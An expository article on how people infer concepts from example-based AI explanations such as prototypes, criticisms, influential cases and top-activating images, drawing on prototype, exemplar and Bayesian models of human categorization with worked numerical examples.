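# What People Infer from Examples Used to Explain AI Models

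## Explaining a model by showing examples

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. A modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to explain decisions. Some methods state a rule, such as "if blood sugar is high and the patient is overweight, then the risk of diabetes is high". Others mark the parts of an input that mattered most, for instance by colouring regions of a photograph. An example-based explanation shows cases and leaves the person to work out what they have in common.

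A doctor who asks why a model flagged a scan might see four earlier scans that the model treats as similar. A researcher who wants to know what one component of a network responds to might see the twenty images that activate it most. Both must infer the target concept, the property that the model or its component actually responds to, from a small set of examples. Examples are appealing because people learn and argue from them all the time, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites user studies in which they did better than several other kinds of explanation. It is harder to tell whether people infer the right concept from them.

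### Kinds of example set

Nearest neighbours are the simplest choice. The method retrieves the training cases closest to a given input, and the designer hopes to convey that the model handles the input much as it handles these cases. The measure of distance determines which cases are retrieved. Comparing raw inputs, for instance pixel by pixel, yields neighbours that reflect the data more than the model. Many methods therefore compare the network's internal activations, so that two images count as close when the network has turned them into similar lists of numbers. The model's output for a neighbour may still differ from its output for the input. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), for example, defines similar examples by their features alone, regardless of the model's predictions.

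A prototype, in XAI, is a case that a method chooses as typical of a class or of a whole dataset. (Psychologists use the word for the central tendency of a category, which may match no real member.) Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, introduced a selection procedure called MMD-critic. It searches for a small set of prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data, and it measures the mismatch with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. For *m* prototypes *z* and *n* data points *x*, the square of that quantity is

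$$MMD^{2} = \frac{1}{m^{2}} \sum_{i,j} k(z_{i}, z_{j}) - \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} k(z_{i}, x_{j}) + \frac{1}{n^{2}} \sum_{i,j} k(x_{i}, x_{j})$$

where *k* is a similarity score, high for cases that are alike. The first term grows when the prototypes resemble one another, so it penalizes redundancy. The middle term rewards prototypes that lie near many data points, and the last term does not depend on the choice at all. The search itself is greedy, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes it: start with an empty list, try every point in the class, and add whichever one lowers the discrepancy most.

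Typical cases don't show where a category ends, so Kim and colleagues add criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. For each data point, the procedure subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the data. It picks the points where this difference is largest in absolute value, with an extra term that keeps the picks diverse. In slides on the method, Kim and colleagues justify adding criticisms by saying that people tend to over-generalize and that atypical cases should limit this.

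*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives an example from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The criticisms for the aeroplane class show planes on white backgrounds or planes of unusual shape, from which a viewer can infer that most planes in the collection are passenger aircraft in the sky. This inference is about the photographs, but the survey also concludes in its caption that the sky background is important for the plane. The pictures alone cannot show that any classifier uses the sky.

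Kim and colleagues also ran a small pilot study, and Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces its figures in a talk with the same title. Four people assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups, such as kinds of fox. They were right 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% after prototypes alone, 55% after randomly chosen images and 56% with the full pool of raw images. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the advantage of adding criticisms to prototypes may be noise. The task also tested what people had learned about groups of animals, not about how a classifier behaves.

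Influential training cases are supposed to show which parts of the training data are responsible for a prediction. One could delete a training case, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but repeating that for every case takes far too much computation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates the result without retraining. It computes a score from the slope of the model's error at the training case and at the test case, together with the curvature of the error over the whole training set. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the training case would probably lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and a negative score means that removing it would probably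 raise that confidence. Influential cases may not resemble one another, partly because the method tends to return outliers, as *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) notes.

Top-activating examples explain a component of the network rather than a whole decision. A feature is a unit or direction inside a network whose activation researchers take to signal some property of the input. To find out which property, they run a dataset through the network, record how strongly each input activates the feature, and show the inputs that activate it most strongly. They leave out inputs that activate it more weakly or not at all.

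A counterfactual example explains a model's output by contrast, showing a case as close as possible to the original that gets a different output. For example, it might show the same patient with lower blood sugar, whom the model predicts to be healthy. Some methods take the counterfactual from real data, picking the nearest case with a different output, called a near miss. Real cases are always plausible, but when data are sparse, the nearest one may differ from the original in many ways at once. Generated cases can be closer to the original, but generated images often look unrealistic. A related type, the semi-factual, is a case as far as possible from the original that still gets the same output.

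A single counterfactual shows only one place where the output changes, which may be too little to learn from. In an experiment with tabular data, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals giving an interval of values significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, while single-point counterfactuals had no significant effect.

The simplest set of examples is a sample of the model's past behaviour, with each input paired with the model's output. The cases may be drawn at random or taken from ordinary use, and they need not be typical, close or influential. Such a set shows how the model tends to behave and where it goes wrong. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave participants sixteen such cases as a baseline before adding further explanation.

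### Why the cases never settle the rule

Suppose a researcher looks at the five images that most strongly activate some feature, and each shows a robin on a snow-covered branch. The feature might respond to any small bird, to robins only, or to snow. All three rules fit the five images perfectly. They come apart on images that the researcher has not seen:

| New image | "Any small bird" | "A robin" | "Snow in the picture" |
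|---|---|---|---|
| Wren on a lawn | active | silent | silent |
| Robin on a lawn | active | active | silent |
| Snowy field, no birds | silent | silent | active |

A sixth image of a robin in the snow would not help. If a robin on a lawn also activated the feature, that would rule out snow, and if a wren did not, that would rule out small birds in general. Well-chosen examples can therefore eliminate some concepts, but no finite number of them can identify a single one. The extension of a concept is the full set of inputs to which it applies. Each unseen input might fall inside or outside the extension, so with *N* unseen inputs the evidence is compatible with 2^*N* different extensions. Twenty unseen images allow more than a million, and each further labelled image only halves that number.

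Most of those extensions correspond to absurd rules that no one would think of. People narrow the choice using the categories they already have, their ways of comparing a new case with remembered ones, and a sampling assumption, which is a belief about how someone chose the examples. When these fit the model badly, people can make two kinds of error. Overgeneralization is inferring a concept that covers inputs the target concept does not, as when the feature responds to robins and the researcher concludes "small birds". Undergeneralization is inferring a concept that leaves out inputs the target concept covers, as when the feature responds to small birds and the researcher concludes "robins". A researcher who concludes "robins" about a snow feature has made both errors, since the rule wrongly includes the robin on the lawn and misses the empty snowy field.

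Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, describes the difficulty using terms from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. An image has countless properties, but an image used as an example is meant to illustrate only a few. The rest are "inert", and a viewer who mistakes an inert property for an illustrated one will generalize to the wrong set of cases. Mann calls an example a sample if it leaves open which property it illustrates, and an exemplar if someone has designed or chosen it to make that clear. (In psychology, an exemplar is instead an individual category member that a person stores in memory.) A snapshot of an unfamiliar bird is a sample, since the bird may be atypical and other species may be in the picture. The drawing in a field guide is an exemplar, because the artist has chosen a typical bird, emphasized its distinguishing marks and left out distracting details.

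By this standard, most of the sets above consist of samples. Mann counts prototypes, criticisms, influential cases and top-activating images as samples because they are real images that come with little guidance on how to read them. A viewer who sees several robins will assume that something about the bird matters, but the classifier may have learned to respond to a watermark or a background. Mann gives a higher rating to synthetic images that maximize a network's response because they have fewer inert properties, though the constraints that make these images look natural reintroduce some of those properties.

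Mann discusses the objection that building an exemplar of a concept seems to require already having the concept. Mann replies that a reliable procedure can generate revealing images of something nobody yet understands. That may be true, but the explanation then depends on the procedure being reliable, which a viewer cannot check by looking at the image. Mann also grants that samples may work well enough in many cases. The paper is philosophical and does not test how often they do.

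Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical training in AI, using paper cards with mock explanations. The tasks were pricing a house, estimating diabetes risk, judging a self-driving car and identifying birds. Participants immediately liked explanations that used similar cases. One said they made intuitive sense and required no thought. After reading about a diabetic with a similar profile, the same participant came to trust the diabetes prediction "on an emotional level". But the cards with similar or typical cases contained little about the AI's decision process. The researchers write that participants' minds "automatically made up such a process by themselves by comparing instances".

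Participants also often missed the intended differences between the types of example. Most mistook typical examples for similar ones. Some were confused when similar cases had different predictions, and some could not tell the highlighted changes in a counterfactual from a display of the most important features. Participants invented decision processes without being prompted, but the interviews cannot be used to estimate how often these would have been correct, because the cards held placeholder content that did not necessarily match what a real explanation algorithm would produce.

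### Measuring what a person has inferred

The most direct way to test whether people have inferred the right concept is to ask them to predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still draws this distinction for explanations of language models. The score, called fidelity, is the rate at which the person's predictions match the model's outputs.

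Fidelity scores can mislead if the test is poorly designed. The film-review classifier that Hase and Bansal used was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have matched it on about 81% of reviews. Such a participant would be using a form of belief projection, predicting that the model will judge a case as they would. Hase and Bansal blocked this strategy by balancing the test between the model's correct and incorrect decisions. They also kept the explained cases apart from the test cases in the forward test, and measured accuracy on the same items before and after adding explanations. Even so, the two kinds of simulation gave different results. Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in the counterfactual test, while in the forward test accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points. A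 good score also shows only that a person's rule agrees with the model on the tested inputs. If the test for the robin feature contained only snowy robins and empty green lawns, people who believed any of the three rules would get full marks.

In a forced-choice test, the person picks from a few options, as in the animal study with its six groups. Scoring is easy and the chance level is known (one in six in that study). But any rule that separates the options is enough to succeed, so the result depends heavily on which wrong answers are included. Asking people to mark the part of the image that activates a feature would immediately show whether they had the bird or the snow in mind. It could not show whether they meant "robin" or "small bird", because both lie in the same patch. Mann makes a similar point about coloured heat maps, which highlight regions of an image but do not show which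 property of the region matters.

Asking people to describe the concept in their own words comes closest to showing what they inferred. Someone who writes "small birds" has revealed an overgeneralization that a prediction test might miss. However, a judge must decide whether the description matches the target concept, and people may follow a rule they cannot put into words. Descriptions can also reveal why predictions fail. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collected written reasons from people predicting a language model's follow-up answers, and found that some relied on an explanation that was persuasive but did not indicate what the next answer would be.

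Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. They can show whether people find an explanation easy, helpful or trustworthy, which matters if anyone is to use it, but they are poor evidence of understanding. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in predictive accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The interval leaves room for a small positive relation, but ratings would give little help in choosing between explanations.

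Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a sharper mismatch between people's preferences and their performance. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate of food as above a certain fat content. They saw either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized. Accuracy was 64% with both, yet participants put slightly more trust in the AI that showed similar plates, and 62% said they would prefer to work with it. In a second experiment, 65 people judged the fat content themselves, aided by the AI's recommendation and the same two kinds of explanation. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with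 ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People who had to study the explanations liked the less demanding kind, while people making a decision could rely on the AI instead of thinking hard. When eleven more participants thought aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the similar plates again, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

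Ratings of example-based explanations also have a more basic problem. A person understands a model when their concept matches the model's, but their rating reflects only their own concept. Someone shown five robins in the snow may decide that the model's concept is "small birds." All five examples fit that rule, so even if it is wrong, it can be as satisfying and convincing as the correct one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that example-based explanations often increased people's reliance on AI predictions even when the predictions were incorrect.

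## How people represent a category: prototypes and stored examples

Someone who has studied a set of examples has to decide whether a new case belongs with them. Psychologists have studied this decision for decades, mostly by teaching people invented categories and seeing how they classify new cases. Two theories have dominated this work. According to the prototype model, people average a category's members and compare the new case with that average. According to the exemplar model, they remember individual members and compare the new case with each of them. Two people who see the same examples can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a new case if one compares it with the average and the other compares it with each example.

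### Distance, similarity and choice

Both models treat a case as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size or colour. The distance between a new case *i* and a remembered case *x* is

$$d(i,x) = \sum_{k} w_{k}\,|i_{k} - x_{k}|$$

where *i<sub>k</sub>* and *x<sub>k</sub>* are the values of the two cases on dimension *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the attention the person gives to that dimension. The attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a person who attends more to colour has less attention left for size. Similarity falls exponentially as distance grows:

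$$s(i,x) = e^{-c\,d(i,x)}$$

Identical cases have a similarity of 1. The sensitivity *c* measures how sharply the person tells cases apart. When *c* is 1, similarity drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.05 at a distance of 3, so close cases count far more than distant ones.

The similarities on separate dimensions multiply because the exponential of a sum is a product. Two items are therefore highly similar only if they are similar in every respect that the person attends to, as Nosofsky (1988) points out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed the multiplicative rule for classification in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* and illustrated it with mannequins. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but one difference, that it is not alive, is enough to keep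 people from classifying it as human.

The models part company over what the person compares the new case with. In the prototype model, it is the average of each category, *p<sub>A</sub>* or *p<sub>B</sub>*, and the probability of choosing category A is

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{s(i,p_{A})}{s(i,p_{A}) + s(i,p_{B})}$$

The best-known exemplar model is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which extends Medin and Schaffer's theory. It adds up the similarities between the new case and every stored member:

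$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{x \in A} s(i,x)}{\sum_{x \in A} s(i,x) + \sum_{x \in B} s(i,x)}$$

Suppose category A has members at 1, 1 and 7 on a line, category B has members at 4, 5 and 6, and a new case lies at 7.5. With only one dimension, the attention weight is 1, and we set *c* to 1 too. A's average is 3 and B's is 5. The new case is 4.5 away from A's average and 2.5 away from B's, which gives similarities of 0.011 and 0.082. Under the prototype model, the probability of A is therefore 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.082), or about 0.12.

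In the exemplar model, the two members of A at 1 contribute almost nothing, but the member at 7 is only half a unit away and has a similarity of 0.607, which brings the total for A to 0.610. The members of B contribute 0.030, 0.082 and 0.223, a total of 0.335. The probability of A is now about 0.65, so the unusual member at 7 has reversed the answer.

That reversal depends on how well the person tells the cases apart. The exemplar model gives A a probability of 0.86 if *c* rises to 2, but only 0.48 if *c* falls to 0.5, because the member at 7 then no longer stands out from its neighbours in B.

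### The evidence for each model

Early support for prototypes came from experiments with dot patterns. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people to classify patterns that were distortions of a few underlying prototypes, without showing them the prototypes. According to Medin and Schaffer's summary of this and similar work, people later classified the unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the training patterns, and better than other new patterns. After several days, they had also forgotten the training patterns more than the prototypes. It seemed natural to conclude that people had formed an average of the patterns and remembered it longer than the individual patterns.

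Medin and Schaffer showed that stored examples could produce both results. The prototype usually lies close to many members of its own category and far from the members of others, so its summed similarity to its own category's stored examples is high even if the person never computed an average. Their theory treats forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, which makes stored cases more similar to one another. A training pattern then loses the advantage of matching its own memory trace, which the unseen prototype never had. Success on an unseen typical case is therefore poor evidence that someone has stored an average.

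To separate the theories, Medin and Schaffer built categories in which two equally typical cases had different neighbours. In their first experiment, geometric figures varied in form, size, colour and position, with two possible values for each. Writing the values as 1 and 0, the training figures were:

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 0000 |
| 1010 | 1011 |
| 0101 | 0100 |

The prototypes are 1111 and 0000, since each consists of the most common values in its category. A prototype model predicts equal accuracy for both, because each matches its own category's prototype completely and the other's not at all. But 0000 differs in only one feature from 0100, which is in the same category, while 1111 differs in only one feature from 1011, which is in the other category. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar formula predicts correct answers 88% of the time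 for 0000 and 78% for 1111. Across four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the exemplar theory explained the data better.

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that such experiments favoured exemplars. The categories typically had about four members each and were hard to tell apart, so memorizing the members was an obvious strategy. Researchers also tended to fit their models to people's responses after long training, when people knew every item well.

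Smith and Minda used larger and better separated categories and tracked people's answers throughout learning. In each of their first two experiments, 32 students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups, with feedback after every answer. Half of the students learned categories with exceptions. For example, one category contained the prototype "gafuzi", five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five letters with "wysero", the other category's prototype. The first experiment lasted 392 trials and the second 560.

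Early in learning, the prototype model fitted people's answers better in three of the four groups. By the end of the longer experiment, the exemplar model fitted clearly better. In the group with exceptions, the exemplar model's squared error fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the prototype model's rose from 0.47 to 0.65. For more than 200 trials, students in this group put the exceptions in the wrong category about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though each exception came up about 16 times in that period and the buzzer sounded after every error. Smith and Minda also checked whether people were simply following a rule about one or two letters, but such rules fitted far worse than the prototype model did.

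A third experiment again used small, poorly separated categories of four words each. The prototype model had no advantage at any stage, and by the end its error was more than five times that of the exemplar model.

Smith and Minda's case for early prototypes rested partly on a failure of the exemplar model. No setting of it could reproduce both the high accuracy on prototypes and the very low accuracy on exceptions. When they made it match the exceptions, it underestimated accuracy on the prototypes by an average of 19 percentage points. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that this confused what people remember with how they turn evidence into a choice. In the formulas above, someone whose evidence favours A by 70 to 30 chooses A 70% of the time. A more decisive person would choose A nearly always. Nosofsky and Zaki allowed for this with a response-scaling parameter γ:

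$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{S_{A}^{\gamma}}{S_{A}^{\gamma} + S_{B}^{\gamma}}$$

where *S<sub>A</sub>* and *S<sub>B</sub>* are the summed similarities to the two categories. With γ at 3, evidence of 70 to 30 leads to A 93% of the time.

Suppose a person learning Smith and Minda's categories attends equally to all six letters, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.6. The original exemplar formula predicts 80% correct on the prototype and 39% on the exception. Setting γ to 3 changes these to 98% and 22%, the pattern that was supposed to require a prototype. γ adds nothing to a prototype model with exponential similarity, because raising its similarities to a power is the same as increasing *c*. Nosofsky and Zaki also objected that Smith and Minda had tested people only on the words they were learning. Classifying new cases is a better test of what someone has generalized, and it is also what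 users of an explanation have to do.

The shift towards exemplars during learning is less vulnerable to this reply, but it may reflect an unusual feature of laboratory experiments. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, noted that category experiments keep repeating every item equally often until the experiment ends. Outside the laboratory, the longer it has been since someone last encountered something, the less likely they are to encounter it again. Remembering individual items is therefore more useful in these experiments than in ordinary life.

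Devraj and colleagues compared prototype and exemplar models using nonsense words like Smith and Minda's, with 60 people in each condition. One group saw all 14 words equally often for 616 trials. The other group saw new words introduced at intervals, with each word appearing often at first and then less and less. The exemplar model's advantage grew over time under equal repetition, as before, but shrank under the more realistic schedule. Accuracy under that schedule fell from 92% soon after a word was introduced to 81% at the latest stage. The main conclusions held when the researchers added response scaling to the models.

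In a second experiment, Devraj and colleagues included zero, two or four exceptions among the 14 words. The exemplar model's advantage grew with the number of exceptions. Without exceptions, the two models fitted almost equally well and followed nearly the same course over time, as one would expect when averages and individual members lead to the same answers.

Brain imaging suggests that people may hold both kinds of representation at once. Bowman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned 29 people who were learning to recognize two species of cartoon animal, the Febble and the Badoon. The animals varied on eight features, and every training animal differed from its species' prototype on two of them. Participants watched labelled animals without responding, then classified a mixture of old and new ones, and repeated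 this cycle four times. Watching labelled cases is much closer to reading an explanation than sorting words with sound feedback is.

During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked an animal's similarity to the prototypes (the prototype signal), and activity in parts of the lateral frontal and parietal cortex tracked its similarity to the training animals (the exemplar signal). However, the prototype signal was not significantly stronger than the exemplar signal in the first two regions. Participants correctly classified about 83% of training animals and 77% of new animals equally far from the prototype, a gap that a pure prototype model cannot explain. In the final test, that gap was no longer significant and only the prototype signals remained. The prototype model best fit the answers of 66% of participants.

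These studies all used artificial categories with a few obvious dimensions. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into ten familiar classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They represented the photographs in five ways, from raw pixels to the internal activations of image classifiers, and fitted prototype and exemplar models to people's choices using each representation. Prototype models that could reweight the dimensions did about as well as exemplar models, even though they compared each photograph with one prototype per class instead of a thousand stored examples.

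The choice of space mattered much more. Activations from two networks trained on labelled images predicted people's choices well, while raw pixels predicted them poorly whichever psychological model was used. Those networks learn to separate classes with simple boundaries, which should help prototype models. However, prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models on raw pixels, which have no such bias. In simulations with complicated categories, Battleday and colleagues found that exemplar models did better when there were few dimensions and many training cases, but the difference disappeared when there were many dimensions. Their participants had also known cats and trucks since childhood, so the results may be weak evidence of how someone represents an unfamiliar category first met in an explanation.

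### Predictions for example-based explanations

People seem able to use either a prototype or stored examples, depending on the shape of the category, how they learn about it and what they can still remember. For someone designing explanations, it is useful to know where the two models agree. The points of agreement below are predictions, because most category-learning experiments give people hundreds of trials with feedback, whereas an explanation usually offers a handful of cases and no feedback.

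Typical cases should be enough when a class forms a single cluster that is well separated from the others. Viewers who average the cases and viewers who remember each one will then classify new inputs in much the same way, as in the condition without exceptions in Devraj and colleagues' experiment. A few prototypes would serve both kinds of viewer, but they have to come from the centre of each class as the classifier defines it. Viewers can only average what they see, so a set drawn from one edge of the class would shift their idea of the whole.

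Exceptions matter when the classifier assigns an outlying group of inputs to a class whose other members lie elsewhere. On the number line, suppose that an explanation shows all three members of B but may or may not include A's unusual member at 7. The models give these probabilities that a viewer will choose A:

| Cases shown for A | New case | Viewer who averages | Viewer who compares with each case |
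|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 7 | 7.5 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 1, 1 | 3.4 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1, 7 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

If the classifier puts the case at 7.5 in A, neither viewer will predict this without seeing the exception, and both will undergeneralize. Adding the exception corrects the viewer who compares new cases with each example, but the averaging viewer still gets the case wrong. The exception also moves the average of A from 1 to 3, so a new case at 3.4 now looks like a member of A to the averaging viewer, although the nearest example belongs to B. If the classifier assigns that case to B, the extra example has caused an overgeneralization.

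This qualifies the argument for adding criticisms, the atypical cases that Kim and colleagues show alongside prototypes. Criticisms should help people who remember them as separate cases but may mislead people who average them with the other examples. A designer could reduce the risk by labelling unusual cases as unusual, or by presenting the class as two clusters with a typical case for each. With two clusters, a viewer who averages would have two averages, at 1 and 7, and would classify the case at 7.5 correctly.

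It is hard to predict whether people viewing an explanation will rely on a general impression or on individual examples. Smith and Minda's students ignored exceptions for hundreds of trials despite constant correction, so viewers might overlook a single odd case in an explanation. But small and poorly separated categories encouraged comparison with individual examples from the beginning, and explanations usually show small sets. The examples may also remain on the screen, so viewers don't have to remember them. People will therefore probably rely more on individual cases while the examples are visible, and more on a general impression once they are gone. An experiment could test this by hiding the examples from half the participants before they predict the classifier's outputs.

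In the exemplar model, the range of cases an example influences also depends on the learner's sensitivity, *c*. An example affects only very similar cases for an expert who notices small differences (high *c*), but a much wider range for a novice (low *c*). Radiologists and patients could therefore form concepts of different breadth from the same four scans. Some algorithms for choosing teaching examples assume a learner who copies the label of the nearest case, which is equivalent to the exemplar model with extremely high sensitivity.

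A mismatch in attention could do more damage than a poor choice between typical and unusual cases. Suppose that a feature responds to robins, and that an explanation shows a robin in the snow that activates it and a wren on a lawn that does not. The new image is a robin on a lawn. It differs from the active example only in its background and from the inactive one only in its species. With *c* at 5, the probability that a viewer will expect the feature to be active is:

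| Attention to species | Attention to background | Probability of "active" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The prototype and exemplar models give identical numbers here because each category has only one example. Adding more snowy robins and more wrens on lawns would not change those numbers. The viewer needs an example that separates species from background, such as a wren in the snow that does not activate the feature.

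Nearest-neighbour explanations are especially prone to this problem. Many of these methods measure distance as the network does, while viewers compare the cases on whatever dimensions they notice. A network may place two scans close together because of their texture, while a doctor thinks they look alike because of the position of a shadow. Battleday and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern, since how they represented the images affected their predictions of human choices far more than whether they used averages or exemplars.

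Both models also need a second category for comparison. Their choice formulas divide the evidence for A by the evidence for A and B together. If an explanation shows members of only one category, as a page of top-activating examples does, B is empty and the formula gives every new input a probability of 1 of belonging to A. Viewers do not conclude that a feature responds to everything. They may supply a contrast, such as ordinary photographs, or accept a new case only if it seems similar enough to the ones they have seen. Neither model specifies how similar is enough. Bayesian theories of generalization derive this from the concepts a person considers plausible and their beliefs about how someone chose the examples.

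## How far people extend a concept from a few examples

Someone looking at a page of images that activate a feature has to decide how different a new image can be before the feature stops responding. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed an explanation for why similarity falls exponentially with psychological distance, a pattern built into prototype and exemplar models. Later researchers used his work to predict how far people extend a concept beyond the examples they have seen.

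In many experiments, people and animals learned that one stimulus had some consequence, then responded less to other stimuli the more these differed from it. Shepard found that responses declined along roughly the same exponential curve across these experiments. He argued that subjects could tell a new stimulus from the old one but judged that it would probably have the same consequence.

Suppose we know only that a bacterium survives at 30 °C. It presumably survives across some range of temperatures around 30, but we don't know where that range ends. Almost every range that includes 30 also includes 31, while only wide ranges reach 50. If we average over all the possible ranges, the probability of survival drops steeply near 30 and then levels off with distance from it. The curve has this general shape whether we expect wide ranges or narrow ones.

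### The size principle

Shepard's analysis dealt with a single example. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several examples, and to concepts that are not ranges on a scale. In their account, a learner considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a possible extension of the concept. The prior, *P(h)*, is how plausible hypothesis *h* seems before any examples appear. The likelihood, *P(X | h)*, is the probability of seeing the examples *X* if *h* is correct. Bayes' rule combines them:

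$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

To judge a new case *y*, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid X)$$

Each hypothesis has a sharp edge, but the sum does not, so the learner can be 60% confident that a borderline case belongs.

The likelihood of the examples depends on how the learner assumes they were chosen. Under strong sampling, the learner assumes that someone drew them at random from the concept. If the concept contains |*h*| items, each draw has probability 1/|*h*|, and *n* independent draws have probability 1/|*h*|<sup>*n*</sup>. Under weak sampling, the learner assumes that someone picked the items without regard to the concept and then found that they belonged to it. The examples then rule out hypotheses that don't fit, but give no evidence about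 which of the remaining ones is correct.

Imagine a viewer who is deciding between two concepts. "Dalmatians" covers 10 items and has a prior of 0.2, and "dogs" covers 100 items, including the Dalmatians, and has a prior of 0.8. After three pictures of Dalmatians, strong sampling gives

$$P(\text{dogs} \mid X) = \frac{0.8 \times (1/100)^{3}}{0.8 \times (1/100)^{3} + 0.2 \times (1/10)^{3}} \approx 0.004$$

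Under the size principle, examples drawn at random from a concept favour the smallest concept that fits them, and this preference grows exponentially with the number of examples. For instance, three random draws from "dogs" would all be Dalmatians only once in a thousand times, while three draws from "Dalmatians" always would be.

| Dalmatians seen | P("dogs"), random draws from the concept | P("dogs"), items picked without regard to it |
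|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.80 |

Because these are the only two hypotheses, the same numbers are also the viewer's probability that a poodle belongs to the concept. Two people who see the same three pictures and start with the same expectations can therefore hold almost opposite views about poodles.

Exemplar models add up similarities, so each extra Dalmatian in category A makes a poodle slightly more likely to be classified as A rather than B. In the Bayesian account with strong sampling, each extra Dalmatian instead makes the poodle less likely to belong to the category. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading models of categorization and generalization make qualitatively different predictions, although the two tasks are closely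 related. When an explanation shows only active images, viewers generalize from one set. Adding a set of inactive images turns the task into a choice between categories, where the number of examples may have the opposite effect.

### When the examples are the strongest ones

Now suppose that a feature responds to all 100 dogs, but most strongly to Dalmatians, so its three top-activating images all show Dalmatians. A viewer who treats these images as random draws will conclude that the probability that the feature responds to dogs in general is 0.004, and will be nearly certain that the concept is narrower than it is. The viewer's arithmetic is correct and the images do activate the feature, but the viewer wrongly assumes that poodles had a fair chance of appearing.

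A viewer who took the ranking into account would need to know how often a feature that responds to all dogs has only Dalmatians at the top. Suppose the dataset has ten pictures of each of ten dog breeds, and every such feature responds most strongly to one breed, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. The likelihood of a page of three Dalmatians is then 0.1 under "dogs" and 1 under "Dalmatians", and the probability of "dogs" is 0.29. The three ranked pictures give only as much evidence as a single random draw, and a fourth Dalmatian would add nothing. The eleventh picture would be informative, because the Dalmatians would have run out and a feature for all dogs would show another breed. In a dataset with thousands of Dalmatians, the viewer would have to look much further down the ranking.

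Viewers could still be wrong if they assumed weak sampling. The viewer who stays at 0.8 is right about this feature only because "dogs" was the most likely hypothesis from the start. If the feature responded only to Dalmatians, that viewer would overgeneralize, and more Dalmatian pictures would not correct the error.

Viewers can also overgeneralize when the target concept is one they are unlikely to think of. Suppose that 30 of the 100 dogs wear collars, that a feature responds only to those 30, and that its top images show a poodle, a beagle and a Labrador, all in collars. A viewer might give "dogs" a prior of 0.999 and "dogs in collars" a prior of 0.001. Even if the pictures were random draws, the probability of "dogs" would still be 96% after three of them. It would fall to 42% after six and 0.6% after ten. But the size principle applies only to concepts the viewer has in mind, so a viewer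 who never considers collars effectively gives "dogs in collars" a prior of zero and will keep believing "dogs" however many pictures the page contains.

### What people infer from three Dalmatians

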